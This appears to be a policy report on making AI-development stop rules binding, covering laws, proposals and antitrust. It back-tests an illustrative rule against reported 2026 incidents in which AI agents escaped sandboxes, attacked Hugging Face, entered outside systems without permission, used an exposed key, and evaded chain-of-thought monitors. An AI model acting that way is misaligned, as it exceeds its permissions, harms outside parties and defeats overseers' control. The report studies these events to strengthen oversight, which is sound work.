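The weakest way to make a trigger binding is to publish the rule. Outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its promise, if it also publishes the readings. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). By then the company's policy no longer contained a commitment to pause. The public learned that the model had crossed the threshold, but nobody outside the company could do anything about it, and the only possible penalty was a loss of reputation.

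Outside evaluators make it harder to hide a breach. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company host a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished product. Evaluators with such access to the Pennsylvania trial could have seen the liver reactions as they happened.

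Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be captured, arguing that if they sit beside Anthropic's staff with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR, the nonprofit Amodei gave as an example, has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

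Karpf is right that evaluators cannot stop anything unless someone gives them the power. But Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had plenty of legal power and still acted too late. Evaluators would be more useful if the rule stopped work whenever they reported a breach, without anyone having to decide.

Access has also fallen short of the promise. Mowshowitz writes on his blog thezvi that companies have given evaluators some access but not everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic kept much of the supporting evidence from the public for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.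 The arrangement is still useful because METR could publish a finding that many people would consider alarming, but readers cannot check that finding for themselves.

A contract can set a definite penalty for a breach. A developer might deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if an evaluator reports that work continued past the threshold, or a cloud provider might reserve the right to cut off the developer's access to chips. In the earlier example of two developers, a developer whose rival continues loses 8 if it keeps its promise to stop and 6 if it breaks the promise. If breaking the promise also meant forfeiting a deposit of more than 2, keeping the promise would be the better choice.

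The parties to a contract can also agree to change it. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any such declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights through 2032 and included models built after the declaration. These changes made the declaration more trustworthy but removed much of its effect. A safety contract should therefore be with someone who gains nothing by waiving it.

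When a licence is required, the developer may not start until a regulator agrees. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and the work waits if the regulator doesn't have enough evidence or time. The regulator can stop the work later by suspending the licence, but regulators can be reluctant to do that to a business already running, as the case of the Davis-Besse reactor shows.

A statute can go further and both set the threshold and require the stop, as the bank capital rule does. Then no official has to choose to act, and undoing the rule takes a public vote.

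| Method | Who detects a breach | Who can stop the work | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone, if the readings are public | Only the company | Reputation |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluators, as far as their access allows | Only the company, unless a law or contract adds someone | Reputation |
| Contract | The other party or an agreed judge | A supplier or a court | Whatever the contract sets |
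| Licence | The regulator, using evidence the developer must supply | The regulator | The right to operate |
| Statute with an automatic stop | Whoever the law names as measurer | The law itself, with courts to enforce it | Fines or prosecution |

### What current law makes automatic

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires AI developers to publish their safety policies. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

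SB 53 sets no capability level at which work must stop, but it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A company that promised in its framework to halt and didn't would be breaking the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the smallest company covered by the main duties takes in within about 18 hours. The developer can also rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

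This gives a company a reason to promise the state less than it promises the public. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and use another in practice.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring a stop. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a standard in Kaplow's sense, because someone would have had to decide afterwards which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and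 $3 million for later ones.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, developers whose models pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission can examine a model, demand safeguards, restrict its sale or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations automatically brings extra duties, but the Act says that the Commission "may" use its enforcement powers, so it can decide whether to stop a model.

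A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act is closer to a trigger. Companies that sign it agree to define risk levels in advance and to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. The companies define the levels and make the first judgement themselves, although the Commission can question both.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force, though the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Its reported terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these would stop a model when it reached a threshold.

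### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay, Amodei moved from what companies should promise to what Congress should require. His outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
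- Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators.
- A model much more capable than its predecessors could not help build the next one until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would slow the frontier itself, by blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The testers would examine security as well as the models. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), auditors would stage simulated cyberattacks to see whether someone could steal a company's weights.

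The last principle is the closest to a suspension trigger. Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve their models, but preferred thresholds based on capability, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Diario TI reports that his example of such an agency was CAISSI, a testing body that already works with Anthropic, and that he didn't suggest any threshold values.

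Of the seven parts of a complete rule, this outline names the action, a kind of indicator and the likely measurer. It implies a restart condition, since work could resume once the safeguards had caught up. It gives no threshold and no time limits apart from the waiting period. It also leaves unclear whether the stop would be automatic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the principle as letting the authorities block a model that lacks the required safeguards. An official could still decide not to use that power, as the nuclear regulator did at Davis-Besse. To turn the principle into a trigger, Congress would have to forbid further training or release until the agency had certified the safeguards.

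Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Liability would help where fines are small, since a company facing billions in damages has more reason to stop than one facing a $1 million penalty. But people can sue only after the harm has happened, and a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

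### OpenAI's version

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal to make developers show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Pachocki had already asked developers to commit to common limits until their ability to monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

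As written, this is much like Amodei's fifth principle, but OpenAI does not say who would enforce it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's text does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

OpenAI wants common standards so that a careful company does not lose ground to a careless one. The lack of an enforcer is therefore a serious gap. If a company can cross the limit without penalty, the others must again be careful without knowing whether their rivals are, which is the situation OpenAI complained about. Altman has separately supported a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, so OpenAI may have left enforcement for later.

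### The case against Amodei's plan

Some critics think Anthropic wants rules that suit Anthropic. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf argues that Amodei favours requirements that Anthropic already meets, which would cost its rivals more than they would cost Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly said that only established firms could afford the lawyers, as reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

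The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. Amodei's proposal would also exempt smaller companies, which answers part of Le Pogam's complaint, though a start-up that reached the frontier would face the full burden at once.

Anthropic's lobbying is stronger evidence for the critics than the motives of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October, a draft federal bill that the company had promoted became public. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI as saying that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. By then it might be too late. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft. Bullock likes most of Amodei's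 essay but predicts that the company will oppose any strong bill. He proposed that someone write the law the essay describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it. This is a good test because Anthropic would find it hard to explain a public refusal.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator with a broad power to block models could favour one company or punish another for its politics. According to Mynavi News's summary of the essay, the authorities would have to follow clear procedures. That is a start, and Congress could also require them to publish their reasons and allow a fast appeal to a court. A trigger also helps, because an official who must act when a measurement reaches a set threshold has less freedom to favour a company than one who may act whenever a risk seems unacceptable. The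 officials who set the threshold would still have a lot of power, so they should have to set it before they know whose model will reach it.

Others think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing in it "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, since a company could evade the requirement by writing one with little in it.

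A stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. The pause would avoid Westover and Sheffield's problem because it does not depend on judging any particular model. The problem would remain for the permanent ban, because someone would have to determine whether a system surpassed human abilities, preferably before it existed.

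Amodei regards a halt as neither feasible nor desirable. Whether his plan is too weak depends largely on the thresholds he left unspecified. The fifth principle could stop the next generation of models if the agency set the thresholds just above today's models and required proof of safeguards, but it would change nothing for years if the thresholds were far higher. Westover and Sheffield's objection applies in both cases, but it is less damaging if uncertainty counts against the developer, so that a model nobody can assess has to wait.

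The most influential objection in Washington concerns China. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. A federal law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, even after the Democrats' victories in the November elections.

Amodei replies that the United States can slow down while also slowing China. He supports tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. He also argues that the American lead, though rarely more than six to twelve months, leaves room for precautions.

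The invented figures used earlier for waiting periods give a rough idea of how long a lead would last. In that example, a 90-day wait slowed a company's research by 19%. If Chinese developers otherwise advanced at the Americans' full speed, they would gain about 0.19 months every month, and a six-month lead would last about 32 months. It would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because they would slow down too. An open-ended stop would use up the lead sooner, and a complete halt would do so in six months. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long suspension than against a waiting period.

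### Agreeing to stop without breaking competition law

Passing a law takes time, so Amodei also wants companies to agree on standards and limits among themselves. He warns that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good, and a promise by rival laboratories to hold back their next models could look like one. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and customers can sue for three times their losses. European law has a similar prohibition but exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers.

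Safety is a weak defence in American antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, on the ground that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A temporary pause to fix a security flaw is a more sympathetic case than a ban on price competition, and a court might weigh its effects instead of condemning it outright, but a company that relied on this would be taking a considerable risk.

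Competition authorities also have good reason to be suspicious. Rivals who meet to discuss safety can agree to provide less of it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Even a sincere pause among AI companies could keep prices high and shut out new competitors.

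The legal risk depends on how the competitor clause is written. A company that stops under an unconditional rule has made no agreement with anyone. With a matching clause, a company announces that it will stop if its rivals do, which is close to inviting them to make a deal. Sharing launch dates or research plans to show that everyone has stopped would increase the risk. An outside evaluator could receive that information instead and report only whether each company had complied. But if the companies jointly hired the evaluator to decide when they must stop, they might still have an agreement.

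Government involvement reduces these risks. If a law or regulator orders the stop, each company is just obeying, and American law generally allows rivals to lobby together for such an order. Companies can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object to a plan. A favourable answer makes prosecution unlikely but does not prevent private lawsuits.

The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against competition claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it for an AI suspension, they would have to find that the danger concerned national defence, supervise the companies' meetings and approve the plan. Congress could also write a narrower exemption that covered only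 a stop called by a named evaluator when a published threshold was reached, and did not let the companies discuss prices or customers.

Informal government involvement may not protect companies from investigation under competition law. In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted California emissions limits that were stricter than those the federal government was planning. The Justice Department then investigated whether the companies had broken competition law, but dropped the case a few months later. If AI companies agreed with one government to suspend deployment, another government that disliked the agreement could investigate them.

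A company can still stop on its own, but competition law is an obstacle to a shared threshold with a shared penalty. OpenAI's proposal would need both to bind a company that wanted to leave.

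## Testing a complete rule against the events of 2026

OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes several times between May and September 2026. The company has published dates for much of what happened, so a designer can back-test a draft rule against those events.

### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an example written for this report, and no company has adopted it. It is meant to catch AI agents that reach systems they are supposed to stay out of.

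1. The developer records every network connection that a training run, test or internal agent makes, on equipment the models cannot reach, and compares it with what the run's written plan allows.
2. Grade one: if a run appears to make a connection that its plan does not allow, the run pauses at once. Staff try to check the alarm within 30 minutes, and the run stays paused until they have.
3. Grade two: if staff confirm that a model has used an outside system without permission, every run of that class stops within four hours.
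4. Grade three: if staff confirm a second case within 90 days, training of the developer's most capable models stops within a day.
5. Staff have 24 hours to confirm or rule out outside access. If they cannot tell, it counts as confirmed.
6. A security team that does not report to the research managers takes the readings, and an outside evaluator can see all of them.
7. Only the outside evaluator may override grades two and three, and only on evidence that the reading was wrong.
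8. After a real alarm at grade one, the run restarts when a named person has recorded the cause and closed the route. At grade two, testers must also have tried and failed to find another way out.
9. After grade three, training restarts when the outside evaluator, who decides what to examine, confirms that the fix works.
10. All three grades apply whatever rivals do. If a grade-three stop lasts more than 60 days and rivals are still training, the evaluator may allow training up to a stated limit and must publish the reasons.

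A class of run means every run that uses the same family of models or the same network. Permission must come from both the run's plan and the owner of the outside system.

The first grade resembles a rule that OpenAI announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI's monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The illustrative rule requires the pause before staff check the alarm, because a paused run loses little and an agent can do a lot in half an hour.

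The indicator is a record of connections rather than the model's reasoning, because reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought on three break-ins by its own models. The monitors would have missed the break-in that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, so the monitors judged that nobody was being harmed.

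### May to September, replayed

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents could fetch software from an internal service. On 12 May one of them used that service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May agents used it to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

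| Date | What staff learned | What the rule required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents had reached the internet from runs that barred it | Grade one at once, grade two within about a day | No stop reported |
| 27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test were probing the internal network | Grade one | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the software service | Grade one | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
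| 20 July | Agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Grade two, and grade three as the second case in 55 days | Began shutting down the tests, and stopped all training of the main model involved on 25 July |
| 11 August | An agent had entered an Australian health service portal on 18 June | Grade three again | Told the Australian government on 10 September |
| 20 September | An agent had reached an outside chatbot | Grade one at once, then grade three | Stopped the run by hand after about two and a half hours, and paused other work by 25 September |

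The rule would have made the most difference in May. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, 46 days after agents first reached the internet through the software service. The model mainly responsible was trained while that route was open. OpenAI later found that the model's attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had increased during training, where they sometimes earned a reward. An early stop could therefore have interrupted this increase as well as the attack. But the May activity occurred in training runs, while the July attack came from cybersecurity tests, which a stop limited to training would have left running. The illustrative rule covers both because they shared a network.

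On 27 June, responders identified the test causing the alarm and saw that its agents were using the software service to pass messages and move around the network. If a rule stopped only "unexplained" activity, staff could have argued that they now had an explanation and let the test continue. A better rule would depend on whether anyone had authorised the activity.

After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. Three attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Tests resumed the next day, and early on 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route. The eighth line therefore requires testers to look for new routes, though they might still have missed the one the agents found.

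OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

By September, detection had improved. OpenAI's monitors detected the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But the run should have stopped automatically and did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The illustrative rule would have failed in the same way if nobody had tested the switch.

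### How long the third grade would last

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article mentions no outside confirmation, which the third grade would have required.

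On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate pilot review that found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

An evaluator also needs to be able to choose what it examines. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June. Anthropic's agreement with METR for its own incidents is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

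Anthropic's agreement initially runs for eight weeks. The 60-day point in the competitor clause leaves time for an investigation that long, but a developer with rivals close behind would still find the rule hard to follow.

### What counts as a second case

Read strictly, the rule would have reached grade three in May. OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour in September. In one, discovered on 25 May, a model had used an exposed access key without authorisation while answering a question about earnings in a California county, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The internet access was noticed at about the same time, which makes two cases within days.

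Stopping all frontier training then would have prevented a lot of trouble. But few executives would have accepted this because of a county's earnings figures, and executives might have abandoned the rule before July.

The same wording would penalise a company for searching its records. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its old tests and found three incidents, then a fourth in August. If the rule counted each incident separately, Anthropic would have had to stop training because of what its search found.

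A small change to the fourth line helps with both problems: count all breaches that happened before the developer declared the weakness fixed as one case, regardless of when staff find them. A second case would then suggest that the fix failed. Under this version, grade three would have fired at OpenAI on 20 July, because the attack came after the tests resumed, and again on 20 September, after the summer's security work. It would not have fired in May, or in August over the older Australian intrusion. Anthropic would have reached only grade two, which stops the class of run involved. Anthropic did something similar when it halted its outside cybersecurity evaluations.

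### The cost of false alarms

Anthropic's search also suggests roughly how many alarms such a rule could produce. In its first review, the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). The fourth incident was in transcripts that this review had missed.

Suppose that a detector catches all six runs but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would then raise 141 false alarms:

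141,000 × 0.001 = 141, and 6/(141 + 6) ≈ 4%.

Only about 4% of the alarms would be real, so the detector would interrupt about 24 harmless runs for every real alarm. If each of the three incidents counts once, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

| Response to every alarm | Time lost for each real run caught |
|---|---|
| Pause one run for 30 minutes | 12 hours of one run |
| Stop a class of runs for a week | 24 weeks |
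| Stop frontier training for eight weeks | Almost four years |

The first response, a half-hour pause, is tolerable. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the pause would lengthen such a run by at most 5%. The other responses would be unworkable, because work would hardly ever restart. By the earlier formula, stopping on an alarm that is 4% likely to be real is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 24 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is much easier to believe when a false alarm wastes half an hour than when it wastes two months of training.

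The later grades can be expensive because they take effect only after reviewers confirm an alarm. If reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100, they will confirm about 1.4 of the 141 false alarms. If they also recognise all six real runs, about 81% of the confirmed cases will be real. Checking all 147 alarms for half an hour each would take one person about two working weeks.

A larger search would need a better detector. After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

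If every first-pass flag had paused a run, there would have been more than a million pauses for each warranted one. Even if the second pass wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the 9.2 million, reviewers would face 9,200 false alarms and about 4,600 hours of work. A developer could reduce this workload by applying grade one only to runs that can use tools and are supposed to have restricted access. Monitoring also adds to computing costs. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

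### Hindsight and signals nobody records

The replay makes the rule look better than it should because its author already knew that the danger would be agents escaping through a network. A committee meeting in April 2026 might have written a rule about biological weapons instead. The change to the fourth line was also based on the same events it now appears to handle well.

Anthropic's incidents are a slightly fairer test, though they were also known when the rule was written. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test's setup had left the connection open. An alarm that compared connections with the network settings might not have gone off, because the settings allowed them. The first line of the rule would have caught the mismatch only if the written plan said "no internet" and the outside company that built the tests had kept the same records.

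A bigger weakness is that people may see a signal without recording it as a breach. The team that noticed the forbidden access in May had the evidence for grades one and two. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July breakdown did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. If nobody had logged the May observation, the replay's first stop would not have happened, and the July attack would have counted as a first case.

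Staff may also understand what happened but classify it as something less serious. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026), but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. The company said it had not disclosed the takeover because it was not a security incident, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Under the illustrative rule, the wiki would count as an outside system, however the company classified the episode.

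Other cases were found late or misread. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Australian intrusion. When it examined the September escape, it found similar cases whose seriousness its monitors had underrated. Reviewers had sometimes assumed that an agent had failed to get out if it had not obtained the information it was seeking, even though its requests had reached outside services.

A developer can reduce these errors by generating the log automatically and letting the outside evaluator read it directly. Waiting for company reports would take too long. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases of misbehaviour within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has set no fixed timetable for complex ones (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The cases most likely to reach grade three are likely to be complex.

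### A checklist for published triggers

Rosenbacke and colleagues want any company's account of who can halt its work to include a tested stop, a named decision-maker, a date and a number that somebody else can measure. The questions below add the parts of a complete rule. The second column applies them to the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August.

| Question | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
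|---|---|
| What reading sets it off, and would two people agree that it had? | A likely breach of a "critical security boundary", which leaves room for argument |
| Who takes the reading? | OpenAI's own monitors |
| What stops, and how soon? | The activity concerned, if staff cannot dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes |
| What happens if nobody decides? | Staff are expected to pause, and OpenAI was still building an automatic stop for tests in late August |
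| Who may override it, and on what evidence? | The safety, security and research teams may continue if they show that the alarm is false |
| Who decides when work restarts? | Not stated in the announcement |
| Does it hold if rivals continue? | The announcement makes no exception for rivals |
| How many false alarms does it cause, and what do they cost? | Not published |
| Has anyone used or tested the stop? | An automatic stop failed on 20 September, and staff stopped the run by hand |
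| When would it have fired in a past incident? | OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |
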